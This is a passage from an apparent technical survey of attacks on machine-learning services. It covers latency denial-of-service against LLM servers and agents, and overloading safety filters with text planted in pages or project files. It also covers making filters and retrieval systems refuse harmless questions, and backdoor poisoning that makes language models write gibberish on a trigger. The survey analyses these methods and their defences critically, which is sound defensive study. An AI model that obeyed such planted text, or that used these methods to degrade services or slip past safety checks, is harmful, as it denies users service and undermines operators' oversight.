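Time to first token rises mainly when requests wait for a place on the server. A rise in time per output token means the server is generating everyone's replies more slowly.

Delay figures often cover only the requests that a server accepts. A server that rejects 60 of every 100 requests and answers the rest within a second has a low 99th-percentile delay, but its goodput is only 40% of demand. Tests of defences therefore need to count rejections as well as delays.

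### When long replies delay other people

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* challenges the assumption that long replies harm other users. It tested an 8-billion-parameter model on a GPU with 48 GB of memory. When 50% to 75% of requests were attacks that produce very long outputs, other users' time to first token rose by only about 3% to 5.7%.

The explanation is continuous batching. If a server handles 16 requests at once, an endless reply occupies one place while the other 15 keep changing hands. The researchers derive an upper limit on the average extra wait that one attack request causes, provided the server has free memory and isn't too busy:

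extra wait ≤ (prefill time of the attack request) / (number of places).

With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, this is 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's reply does not appear in the formula.

However, the limit applies only to a single attack request. If attackers hold 12 of the 16 places, everyone else has to share the other four. That may be enough on a quiet server, but on a busy one a queue will form. The attack also made replies appear about 7% more slowly, because the chip has to read the caches of all active requests at every decoding step.

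Much larger delays begin when the KV cache runs out of space. The researchers describe three states of the scheduler, the software that decides which requests run:

- In the idle state, there is enough free memory for new requests to start.
- In the saturated state, the request at the front of the queue does not fit. If the scheduler never lets others overtake, they all wait, even those that would fit. For example, with room for 500 tokens, a request that needs 2,000 holds up ten others that need only 50 each.
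- In the thrashing state, running requests outgrow the memory. The scheduler interrupts the one that started most recently and puts it back at the front of the queue. The server later has to recompute its cache or copy it back from slower memory, and may then have to interrupt it again.

Thrashing favours the attacker because a few extra tokens can trigger an interruption, while the work of recomputing a long request can grow with the square of its length. The researchers' attack, Fill and Squeeze, uses long replies to fill the memory and shorter ones to keep it at the limit. The table shows how its basic version affected other users' time to first token.

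| Model | Average without attack | Average during attack | 99th percentile without attack | 99th percentile during attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.15 s | 11.05 s | 0.27 s | 400 s |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.13 s | 97.83 s | 0.21 s | 168 s |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.08 s | 5.31 s | 0.14 s | 110 s |

The paper's headline slowdown of 75 to 742 times covers the first two models. The slowdown for the third was about 68 times. Each run cost the attacker less than a dollar in tokens.

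The same experiments weaken the claim that attacks based on long replies are "largely ineffective". One older attack, Engorgio, barely changed the time to first token. But another raised its 99th percentile on Qwen3-8B to 58 seconds, and a third delayed users of the DeepSeek model by an average of 13.29 seconds, more than the basic version of Fill and Squeeze did. On SGLang, a different serving program, an older attack produced an average delay of 267 seconds on Gemma3-12B, compared with 212 for the new one. SGLang sets aside room for up to 4,096 future tokens for each request it accepts, so it can start refusing requests while some memory is still free.

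More accurately, long replies do little harm to other users until they fill the server's memory, and after that they do a lot. This fits the ThinkTrap experiment described earlier, in which five attack requests a minute could nearly stop a private server as long requests piled up.

Spare capacity therefore matters a great deal. When the researchers spread a model over eight GPUs, an attack of the same strength had little effect. In a simulation based on records of real traffic, the attack cost about 40% less at busy times because ordinary users had already filled much of the memory. They used vLLM's default settings, with no per-customer memory quota. They did not attack a commercial service, so the results apply most directly to companies that run their own small servers.

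### Diverting work to a shared cloud model

An attacker can also overload a server by shifting work to it from other devices. *GateDrain* studies a system in which a small image classifier on a device handles easy pictures and passes difficult ones to a larger model in the cloud. The small model takes 1.3 milliseconds per picture. The large one takes 27.4 milliseconds, so the cloud server can handle about 36.5 pictures a second.

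The device subtracts the probability of its second choice from that of its first, and sends the picture to the cloud if the difference is below 0.72. A picture that is 90% likely to be a cat and 5% likely to be a dog stays on the device, while one with probabilities of 60% and 30% goes to the cloud. The attacker alters the pixels slightly to reduce the difference. This raised the share of pictures sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%, the 2.16-fold increase in demand mentioned earlier.

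The effect on the cloud server depends on how much of the traffic the attacker controls. If devices handle Λ pictures a second in total and a fraction φ of them come from attackers, the number reaching the cloud is about

Λ · [0.46(1 − φ) + φ].

At 50 pictures a second with no attackers, the server's load is 23, or 63% of its capacity. If attackers send half of those 50 pictures, the load rises to 36.5, the server's full capacity.

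With half the traffic hostile, the 99th-percentile delay for legitimate cloud requests was between 1.64 and 1.74 seconds in all four arrival patterns tested. Without the attack, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 seconds, depending on how unevenly requests arrived. The reported amplification varies from 2.26 to 12.8 because of this difference in normal delays. The largest factor comes from the pattern with the shortest normal delay, though its users waited about as long under attack as users in the other cases.

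Attackers with less knowledge also had some success. Those who could see only whether a picture went to the cloud raised the share of pictures sent there to 88.5%, and adding a single fixed pattern to every picture raised the share from 45.9% to 78.8%. An attacker who can choose any picture may not need to alter it, since naturally confusing pictures also go to the cloud.

The evidence for the delays is weaker than the evidence for the diversion. The researchers measured processing times on real hardware but simulated the queue, left out network delays and processed one picture at a time. The attacker also had to control about half of the traffic. Altering the pictures also reduced accuracy. The large model classified 82.4% of the altered pictures correctly, compared with 90.6% of the originals.

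### Agents that make too many calls

An agent can use much more computation than a single reply requires, because after each tool call it reads the result and decides whether to make another. If each model call is capped at M output tokens and the agent makes n model calls, it can generate up to n · M tokens. The cap therefore does not limit the computation for the whole task unless something also limits n.

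In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested an attack by someone who controls a tool that an agent uses. The tool keeps postponing its real result, and its messages lead the agent to call it again and write a long request each time. It eventually returns the correct result, so the agent can finish the task and the user may notice only the delay.

Across six models and two collections of tasks, the attack raised the average output per task to between about 57,000 and 90,000 tokens. The headline amplification factor of 658 comes from a model whose output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255. The smallest factor, 65.5, comes from a model whose output rose from 1,298 tokens to 85,037. The attack added more tokens to the second model's output, although the factor was a tenth as large.

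The share of tasks in which the attack worked and the agent still gave a correct answer was 2 to 19 percentage points below the agents' normal success rate. Checking the final answer would therefore miss most of these attacks.

The attack did affect other users of the same server. On a machine with eight GPUs, the throughput of an ordinary workload running alongside it fell by about half on average, and by 66% in the worst case. The KV cache, normally less than 1% full, peaked at between 35% and 74% during the attack. It never filled, so the slowdown probably came from competition for the GPUs rather than from the blocked queue described above. OverThink, which lengthens the model's reasoning in a single reply, had little effect on other users in the same tests. However, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues used an emulator with simplified tools and did not report how long individual users waited.

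### Overloading the safety filter

Many agents have a second language model that reads each planned action and the web pages or files behind it, then decides whether to allow the action. The agent must wait for this safety filter, often called a guardrail, before continuing. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can overload the filter by placing text in something the agent reads.

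Puzzles and strange strings of characters barely lengthen the filter's reasoning because its instructions are to assess the text, not solve it. On one filter, six earlier attacks lengthened the reasoning by at most 20%. Zhou, Wang and colleagues wrote text that resembled the filter's safety checklist, and the filter kept extending its analysis. This made the reasoning 27.7 times as long on the same filter, and 13 to 63 times as long across eight models.

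The delays spread when several agents shared a filter. In one test, a supervising agent gave tasks to four others, one of which had received the attacker's text. Checking that agent's work took more than 12 minutes. Total throughput fell by only 23.3%, but the other agents waited between 113 and 146 seconds, which would make many interactive services unusable.

In attacks through messages between agents, the largest delay for a single check was 148 times the normal one. The average was 8 times, which is a better guide to what an operator should expect. With coding agents, text in a project's description file increased the filter's reasoning by an average of 25.9 times. Such a file can stay in the project for months and affect the agents of every developer who uses it, without further effort by the attacker.

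### Limits on the way in and on the way out

Gu and colleagues distinguish limits on the work entering a computationally intensive stage from limits on the results leaving it. An object detector can avoid comparing low-scoring boxes by discarding them before it looks for duplicates. Comparing all the boxes and then reporting only the best 100 gives equally tidy output but doesn't reduce the number of comparisons.

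Developers can make the same mistake with language models. If an application displays only the first 200 words of a reply, the model still generates the rest. An output cap on the server prevents this by stopping the decoding.

Rate limits on incoming requests help only if they count what strains the system. A limit of ten requests a minute counts a greeting the same as a request for a 100,000-token reply, so limits on tokens or computing time are more useful. The defence in *GateDrain*, Bounded Escalation, counts the pictures that devices try to send to the cloud rather than all the pictures they process.

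Each source gets a budget of five cloud requests plus another 0.69 per second, about 1.5 times what an ordinary client needs. If 25 attackers each send one cloud request per second, only about 17 of their 25 requests per second get through once they have used up their initial allowance. But if each attacker splits into ten identities that each send one request every ten seconds, every identity stays within its budget and all 25 requests per second get through.

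Bounded Escalation therefore also gives logged-in clients priority and reserves half of the queue's capacity for them. In a simulated flood from many identities, only 0.1% of cloud requests from logged-in clients took longer than 100 milliseconds, compared with 90.5% of those from legitimate clients who had not logged in.

An optional shared limit reduces the delay for the second group by capping total cloud requests from clients who have not logged in, but it raised the rejection rate for these clients' legitimate requests from 2.8% to 52.1%. The settings make a rate near this almost inevitable. Attackers send 25 requests a second and legitimate clients about six, and the limit admits only about 15 of these 31 without distinguishing attackers from legitimate clients.

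Clients whose requests are rejected still get the small model's answer. The researchers estimate that this lowers accuracy across all legitimate clients from 89.7% to 85.5%. Rejecting requests reduces some of the delay but produces more wrong answers, which may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs but not for reading medical scans.

### Protecting the memory of a language-model server

A quota on KV cache is the language-model equivalent of a cloud budget. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* recommends giving each paying entity a quota low enough that it can't fill the memory alone. Quotas for each account are weaker because one attacker can open several accounts.

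The scheduler could also let small requests overtake a large one that does not fit, which would remove most of the blocking. But someone with a long document might then wait indefinitely while shorter requests go first. Interrupting the request that uses the most memory would disrupt attackers more than interrupting the newest one, but it would also disrupt legitimate users with long documents. The researchers discuss these changes without testing them, so their effect on either group is unknown.

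The evidence for limits on length is better. The researchers tried the attack on Llama-3.1-8B, which they ran with a maximum context of 8,192 tokens and which tended to finish its replies early. The average time to first token was 127 milliseconds during the attack and 144 without it, so the attack caused no visible delay. The researchers reject strict caps as a long-term solution because many applications need long contexts.

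A cap can also harm ordinary users. In the chatbot experiment described earlier, a cap at about ten times the median length would have cut off roughly one ordinary reply in a hundred, and these may well be the replies to the hardest questions. A reasoning model may reach the cap before it begins to answer, in which case the operator pays for thousands of reasoning tokens and the user gets nothing. Setting different caps for different kinds of task would reduce this problem, though an attacker would aim for the highest cap.

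The natural limits for agents are on the number of tool calls and the total tokens per task. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues found that such limits reduced the damage but did not stop the attack, which still used up most of the allowance. Even so, at $20 per million output tokens, a limit of 10,000 tokens would cut the cost of a task that otherwise generates 85,000 from $1.70 to $0.20. That solves most of the problem for an operator who is mainly worried about the bill, provided that few legitimate tasks need more than 10,000 tokens.

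### What should happen when a check runs out of time

If a safety filter has a time limit, the operator must decide whether to allow or block an action when its check times out. Zhou, Wang and colleagues tested both options on ten shopping tasks with a limit of 30 seconds. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. During the attack, it completed six when the software allowed actions whose checks timed out, but in one of them it submitted a payment that the filter had not reviewed. When the software blocked them instead, it stopped 34 of 55 actions and the agent completed three tasks.

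Ten tasks are too few to show that success rates changed, but the mechanism is clear enough. Allowing unchecked actions turns a delay into a security hole, while blocking them causes the denial of service the attacker wanted. An operator could allow harmless actions, such as scrolling, and block only payments or deletions. The operator could also ask a person to decide, but an attacker could then flood that person with requests, as in MITRE's chaff-data category.

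A more powerful filter may not help. Zhou, Wang and colleagues argue that stronger models follow the misleading checklist more faithfully and so produce longer analyses. Their results are mixed. In the shopping test, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 27.6 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by only 6.9.

Filters that give short verdicts look more promising. One called ShieldAgent normally writes about 170 tokens per check because its developers trained it to stop after a brief analysis. The researchers lengthened its output 18-fold, but only by forcing it to continue past its normal stopping point, which an attacker who can only plant text on a web page usually couldn't do. But a filter with less room to reason may miss more of the complicated attacks it is meant to catch.

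### Detection and early termination

Some defenders try to recognise attacks before or during generation. A common method is to measure perplexity, which is how poorly a language model predicts a text. Strings of random-looking tokens have high perplexity, so a filter can catch attacks that rely on them, but it does not catch attacks in ordinary language. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues set their threshold at the highest score of any normal tool description. For one detector this was 59, and the text of their attack scored only 13. Software that reviewed the agent's whole sequence of actions flagged less than 3% of the attacks, probably because it checked for harmful content and each step looked like a normal part of the task.

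*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* suggests monitoring customers' behaviour instead, and slowing down those who repeatedly get maximum-length replies. This could work against attackers who use their own accounts. But if the attacker has planted text in a tool or a web page, it would slow down the victim, because the long replies go to the victim's account.

Early termination stops a suspicious reply while the model is still writing it. *PD3F* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a defence framework for language models, uses this approach. Unlike a fixed cap on length, early termination can in principle let a long proof finish but end a pointless loop after a few hundred tokens.

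Because attacks are rare, a detector can stop far more legitimate replies than attacks. Suppose 100 of 100,000 replies are attacks, and a detector stops 90% of the attacks and 1% of the legitimate replies. It stops 90 attacks and 999 legitimate replies. If each attack takes 100 times the normal amount of work, stopping those 90 saves at most about 8% of the server's total work. That saving hardly justifies cutting off 999 legitimate replies when the server is half empty, but it might when memory is nearly full, so an operator could reserve early termination for those times.

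## Experiments in which the service replies but the reply is useless

An endpoint can answer every request within a second and still give users only useless replies, such as refusals, fluent evasions or random characters. Refusals are short, so an attack that causes thousands of them lowers the average response time and the number of tokens generated. An operator who monitored only uptime, delay and cost might conclude that the service had improved.

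### Safety filters that reject harmless requests

Many services have a safety filter that labels each request as safe or unsafe. Most attackers want to get harmful requests past it, but Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) made filters reject harmless requests in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, first released in 2024.

In the researchers' main scenario, the victim's own software adds a template to each request, and the attacker has inserted a short string into that template. The attacker could do this through a software flaw or by preparing a template that the victim downloads. To find the string, the researchers began with an openly harmful request that the filter blocks. They replaced and deleted words, keeping versions that still set off the filter but were shorter and looked less harmful. The best strings for one filter were about 30 to 40 characters long and made little sense to a reader.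 The researchers also tested attackers who can poison a model's fine-tuning data.

The table shows the average share of harmless requests that each model rejected. Llama Guard 3 is an openly released filter from Meta, while the other two are chat models that refuse requests themselves. A dash means the researchers reported no result.

| Attacker's access | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
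| White-box, string at the end of the request | 98.8% | – | – |
| Black-box, string at the end of the request | 85.1% | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| String developed on Llama Guard 3 | – | – | 0.7% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | – | 57.4% | 2.3% |
| Poisoned fine-tuning data and a trigger in the request | – | 77.8% | 12.5% |

The attack works best on a filter that the attacker can download and study. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that GPT-4o resists the attack because it reasons step by step, but this explanation is doubtful because GPT-4o doesn't generate reasoning tokens before it answers. Their introduction describes the 77.8% result as universal denial, although that result depends on a trigger sentence in each request.

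An attacker who can edit files on someone's computer could simply stop the software from working, but this attack is harder to diagnose because the user sees what looks like an overcautious filter. It is also hard to prevent by adjusting the filter. The researchers tried two existing defences, and both reduced the attack's success. But with these defences the filter caught fewer than 30% of harmful requests, and it rejected more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

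### Documents that block an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation lets a model answer from documents outside its training data. The system converts the question and every document into embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. It then copies the documents closest to the question into the prompt. Anyone who can add a document to the collection, such as a product review or a wiki page, may therefore be able to influence the answer.

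Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, used a single "blocker" document to stop a system that retrieves documents to answer questions from answering a particular question. The document begins with the question itself, which made the system retrieve it more than 97% of the time. The rest is a short sequence of tokens that the researchers refined in rounds. In each round they tried about 32 replacements for one token, asked the system the question each time, and kept the version whose reply most resembled a refusal.

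This attacker has to know the wording of the question, query the system repeatedly and edit their own document. They don't need to know which models the system uses or see anyone else's documents. On six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, one blocker stopped the system from answering 28% to 73% of the questions it had answered before. The rate depended on the model, the document collection and the kind of refusal the researchers aimed for. The prompt usually still contained four genuine documents.

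The search averaged 160 rounds, or about 5,000 test queries, each with a different version of the document. Someone who edited the same product review 5,000 times would be conspicuous, and would have to wait for the system to index each version. They could run the search on their own copy of the system, but would need to guess which model it uses. Blockers made for one model stopped at most 19% of answers from the other small models and at most 13% from larger or commercial ones. Shafran and colleagues also ran the search directly on three commercial models, with only ten questions each, and blocked one to three answers per model.

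The blockers are easy to spot because they look like gibberish and so have high perplexity. For a text of n tokens, perplexity is

PPL = exp(−(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)),

where p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Genuine documents had an average perplexity of about 16, while the blockers averaged 291.

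Rewording the question also helps. When another model paraphrased each question before the search, the system usually still retrieved the blocker, but the attack's success rate fell to 2–16%. But paraphrasing alone made 5–14% of questions lose their answers, although 6–10% gained one. Another defence, SecAlign, fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text. In a test with 20 questions, it reduced the success rate from 25–60% to 5–20%.

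*Hoist with His Own Petard* (Suo, Shang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that avoids the search. The planted text contains an openly dangerous request and wording that draws the model's attention to it, so the model's safety training makes it refuse. The attacker only has to add documents, without querying the model. With one document per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the target questions from the HotpotQA collection and about 25% of those from two other collections. GPT-3.5 refused 95% of the HotpotQA questions, and 69% and 45% of those from the other two.

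Suo and colleagues excluded questions that their system could not answer even without an attack. These made up 43% of HotpotQA but 13% of the other two collections, so HotpotQA may be an unusually easy target. Openly dangerous requests are also easy to recognise, and an operator could scan for them before adding a document to the collection.

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) avoided both strange strings and dangerous requests. They aimed for fluent replies that discuss the subject without answering the question, which they call soft failures. For example, if asked where a famous song came from, the system might describe the song and then say that the sources disagree.

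To produce such replies, the attacker uses one language model to write and revise the planted document and another to score the system's reply by whether it resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much it adds. The attacker keeps the documents that lower this score without causing an outright refusal. The attacker needs only to query the system and add one document per question. On three open models with 7 or 13 billion parameters, the attack caused soft failures 80% to 98% of the time, and fewer than 15% of replies were outright refusals.

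The researchers used the same score to guide the search and to count successes, so the attack may partly exploit biases in the scoring model, though a check by four graduate students supported the scores. The tested models date from 2023, and the researchers ran only limited tests on commercial models. Newer models may be better at ignoring an unsupported claim that sources disagree.

Standard detectors did badly. Software designed to recognise refusals found almost none. In one collection, perplexity was little better than chance at identifying the planted documents, and in a collection of financial questions the planted documents had lower perplexity than the genuine ones. A defender could flag unusually fluent documents, but this would also flag a lot of well-edited text.

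Retrieving more genuine documents didn't help either. When the number of retrieved documents rose from four to ten, the attack's success rate on Mistral-7B, one of the open models, rose from 86% to 92%. By contrast, an increase from three to ten documents cut the success rate of Shafran and colleagues' blockers on another open model from 72% to 26%. A plausible reason is that genuine documents dilute the strange string in those blockers, whereas a claim that the sources conflict casts doubt on all of them.

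Shafran and colleagues argue that models with better safety scores are easier to block, because a model that readily declines doubtful requests is easier to push into declining harmless ones. Llama-2-7B had the best overall score on one benchmark and was the easiest to block, but the evidence is weak because the comparison included only three models. In tests by Suo and colleagues, GPT-4 resisted attack better than the older GPT-3.5.

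### Gibberish on command

An attacker can also make a model's replies useless by publishing text that its developer will later collect as training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how much text this takes. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

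The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each normally received about 20 tokens of training data per parameter, a common rule for using a fixed computing budget well. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual data to see whether the amount of clean text mattered by itself. They trained each combination three times.

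The researchers tested each model on 300 prompts, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the replies. They counted an average increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably worse. The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned share therefore fell more than twentyfold without weakening the attack. The theorem on malicious noise described earlier measures an attacker's power by the share of data they control, but the number of documents is a much better guide to whether this backdoor works. Larger training sets could make the attack easier, because they offer more places to plant the same 250 documents.

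Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which could offset the dilution of poisoned documents by clean data. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the amount of clean data made little difference even between models of the same size. Ordinary documents almost never contain the trigger, so training on them may do little to undo what the model learns from the poisoned ones.

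The pattern also held for a backdoor that made models switch from English to German. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, it took 50 to 90 poisoned examples to raise the attack's success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000. In another model, however, the attack took more poisoned examples when many of them appeared in the same training step.

Perplexity works well for detecting random tokens but is a poor general measure of uselessness. A reply that repeats one word has very low perplexity, and a soft failure can look as natural as a good answer. A list of random passwords has high perplexity but may be what the user wanted. An average increase in perplexity also doesn't show how many replies were unusable.

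Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, counted individual replies instead. They classed a reply as gibberish if its perplexity, measured with another model (Llama-3-8B-Instruct), was above 100, which means roughly that the typical token had a probability below 1%. They poisoned 0.1% of the training data for models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. They then used alignment training to turn these text predictors into helpful and harmless chatbots, first with example answers and then with pairs of better and worse answers.

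After this training, up to 100% of replies to prompts with the trigger were still gibberish. Without the trigger, the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones, so ordinary tests would probably not have revealed the backdoor. A different backdoor, meant to make the models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive the same training.

The gibberish backdoor also survived when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. Since every model was trained on 100 billion tokens, that is about a million poisoned tokens, more than twice as many as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. It is therefore unclear whether a backdoor from 250 documents would survive too, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor did. They found that further training greatly weakened their language-switching backdoor, but this training specifically taught the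 models to answer German questions in English. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor could hardly target it so precisely.

Both studies trained models on a much smaller scale than commercial developers do. One used a model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens of training data, and Zhang, Rando and colleagues used about 5% of the data in a full run. Developers also filter their data, and a perplexity filter might remove documents full of random characters. In both studies the researchers added the poisoned documents directly to the training set, so it remains unknown how many an attacker would have to publish for 250 to reach it.

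The attacker must also get the trigger into a prompt. Zhang, Rando and colleagues suggest that website owners could put it on their own pages to stop models from using the pages. A system that retrieved such a page to answer a question would then write gibberish.

### Is this denial of service?

Most of these researchers call their attacks denial of service, and Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues call soft failures a threat to availability. These terms make sense from the point of view of the user, who gets no usable output. A refusal also needn't contain anything false, so it seems odd to call it inaccurate. Shafran and colleagues describe refusals as neither correct nor incorrect.

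The argument for calling the attacks a loss of integrity is that the attacker changed a document, a template or a model. The hardware and the queue are unaffected, so extra chips would not help. The operator has to find and remove the document, restore the template or retrain the model. NIST's taxonomy also puts backdoors under integrity.

A refusal can also mislead users. Shafran and colleagues consider an employee who wants to hide customer complaints. If a manager asks about complaints and the system replies that it has no information, the manager may conclude that there are none. This attacker wants people to keep trusting the system, which is the opposite of the erosion that MITRE describes.

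Soft failures are even closer to wrong answers because they can rely on invented disagreements. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) goes further by planting a document that states the correct answer, denies it and argues for a wrong one, which the system may then repeat. Despite the paper's name, the document doesn't cause refusals. The attack's success depended strongly on the model. This is clearly an attack on integrity, although it works in much the same way as soft failures, through a single document that creates a conflict.

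One reasonable way to classify a useless reply is by what the user believes after reading it. Users who receive gibberish or an open refusal know they still need an answer, so "denial of service" fits. A user who now thinks experts disagree about a settled fact has received false information, so "loss of integrity" fits better.

"Denial of service" is a stretch for attacks that block a single question. In the tests by Shafran and colleagues, the system never retrieved a blocker for any question other than its target. If a system receives 10,000 different questions and normally fails to answer 13% of them, one successful blocker raises the number of unanswered questions from 1,300 to 1,301. No alarm based on the overall refusal rate would detect that change. To detect the attack, the operator would have to ask the blocked question again and compare the reply with an earlier one. Even this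 would miss a backdoor unless the test happened to include the trigger.

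## Experiments that lower a model's accuracy

An attacker can also make a model give more wrong answers while it still responds to every request. A spammer who rewords one message to get it past a filter causes a single error. A business rival who corrupts the filter's training so that it rejects one company's mail causes errors only for that company. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's accuracy in general. Researchers have studied such declines since 2006. That year, according to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack degraded software that wrote rules for recognising computer worms.

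### Two nested problems

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, describe poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first. The attacker adds poisoned examples P to the clean training data T, and the victim trains a model on both. The attacker's problem is

max over P of L(V, w*), where w* = argmin over w of L(T ∪ P, w).

The model's parameters are w, and L is its loss, which measures how badly it does on a set of examples. The second half of the formula describes ordinary training, in which the victim looks for the parameters w* with the lowest loss on the training data. The attacker wants w* to do as badly as possible on V, a set of clean examples that stands in for the victim's future inputs. The number of poisoned examples is at most ε times the number of clean ones.

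Suppose a spam filter looks only at the number of links in a message. Its training data contains legitimate messages with 1, 2 and 3 links and spam with 7, 8 and 9. For each class, training finds the centre that minimises the sum of squared distances to the examples, which is their average. The centres are 2 and 8, and the filter assigns each new message to the class with the nearer centre, so the boundary is at 5. It correctly classifies all eight test messages, which are legitimate ones with 1, 2, 3 and 4 links and spam with 6, 7, 8 and 9.

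The attacker now adds one message with x links and the label "legitimate". The legitimate centre moves to (6 + x)/4, with these results:

| Links in the attacker's message | Legitimate centre | Boundary | Correct test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such message | 2 | 5 | 8 of 8 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 5.75 | 8 of 8 |
| 20 | 6.5 | 7.25 | 6 of 8 |
| 30 | 9 | 8.5 | 3 of 8 |
| 40 | 11.5 | 9.75 | 4 of 8 |

A mislabelled spam message with a typical 8 links does no harm. One with 30 links moves the legitimate centre past the spam centre, so the filter marks all the legitimate mail as spam. Using more than 30 links makes the attack slightly weaker, so the attacker can't just choose the strangest message and has to work out how each one would change the trained filter. The filter's owner could defend against this by discarding training messages with more than nine links, the most in the clean data. The boundary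 could then not move beyond 5.875, and every test answer would still be right.

Testing every possible set of poisoned examples on a neural network is impractical, because each test would require retraining the network. Attackers instead estimate how a small change to the poisoned examples would shift the trained parameters and how that shift would affect the loss. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes back-gradient descent, a shortcut that avoids solving the training problem in full. It also notes that attackers can adapt the two-level formula to targeted attacks and backdoors.

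### The spam filter and the support vector machine

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, tested the spam-filter attack described earlier on SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives each word a score based on how often it appears in each kind of mail. If there are S spam messages and H legitimate ones, and the word appears in s and h of them respectively, its raw score is

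H · s / (H · s + S · h).

SpamBayes combines the scores of the most informative words in a message and labels it legitimate, spam or unsure. If "invoice" appears in 10 of 5,000 spam messages and 40 of 5,000 legitimate ones, its score is 0.2, which makes a message containing it look more legitimate. An attacker who sends 101 spam messages containing the word raises its score to about 0.73. The attacker can do this to almost every word at once by filling each message with a dictionary.

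Nelson and colleagues trained a spam filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection of real email. When attack messages made up 1% of the training set, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. The attacker took words from a list of the 90,000 most common in online newsgroups, which worked better than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. A limit on the length of training messages would have forced the attacker to send many more.

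The researchers also tried a targeted version, in which the attacker wants to block one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in the target and added 300 attack messages to a 5,000-message inbox changed the target's classification 60% of the time.

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) came closer to the two-level formula. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary that leaves as wide a margin as possible. Only the examples near or beyond that margin determine where the boundary goes, so it is possible to calculate how a small change in one example would move it. Biggio and colleagues copied an image from one class and gave it the other class's label. They then altered the image step by step in whatever direction most increased the loss on separate examples,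 retraining the classifier after each step.

In "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines", Biggio and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they illustrate, a single poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack gradually made a 7 labeled as a 1 look more like a 1, so a person checking the labels might not have objected to it. The error rates varied a lot between runs because the datasets were so small. The attacker also knew all the training data. Lu and colleagues later found that this attack grew weaker as the training set grew, even when the poisoned share stayed at 3%.

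### Why deep networks are harder to degrade

Deep networks resist the simplest form of poisoning well. Lu and colleagues added wrongly labelled pictures equal to 3% of the training set for ResNet-18, an 18-layer network. Its held-out accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell only from 94.95% to 94.79%.

Their own attack did more damage. They trained a second network to alter thousands of pictures together while leaving the labels correct. They repeatedly adjusted this network to increase the victim's loss, letting a copy of the victim train for 20 steps between adjustments. With the same 3% of the training data poisoned, ResNet-18's accuracy fell to 89.41%, roughly doubling its error rate. The attack took 162 hours on eight GPUs.

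A later attack, described in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), begins with the desired result. The attacker damages the parameters of a trained copy directly, then looks for poisoned examples that would make a victim's training settle on those parameters. Training settles where the gradients, which are the directions in which the examples push the parameters, cancel out. The attacker therefore needs

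g(T) + ε · g(P) ≈ 0

at the damaged parameters, where g is the average gradient over a set of examples.

This also sets a minimum amount of poison. For logistic regression, a simple two-class classifier, a poisoned example can push against the clean data with a strength of at most about 0.28 in the relevant direction. If the clean data push with an average strength of 0.14, the attacker needs at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. With less poison, no choice of examples will make those exact parameters a resting point. For deep networks, meeting this minimum is necessary but may not be enough.

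The table compares the attacks when the number of poisoned examples is 3% of the number of clean ones. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits, and TinyImageNet is a collection of photographs, which are harder to classify.

| Data and network | Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Wrong labels | 94.95% | 94.79% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Lu and colleagues | 94.95% | 89.41% |
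| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Gradient cancelling | 94.95% | 81.22% |
| MNIST, convolutional network | Lu and colleagues | 99.13% | 98.02% |
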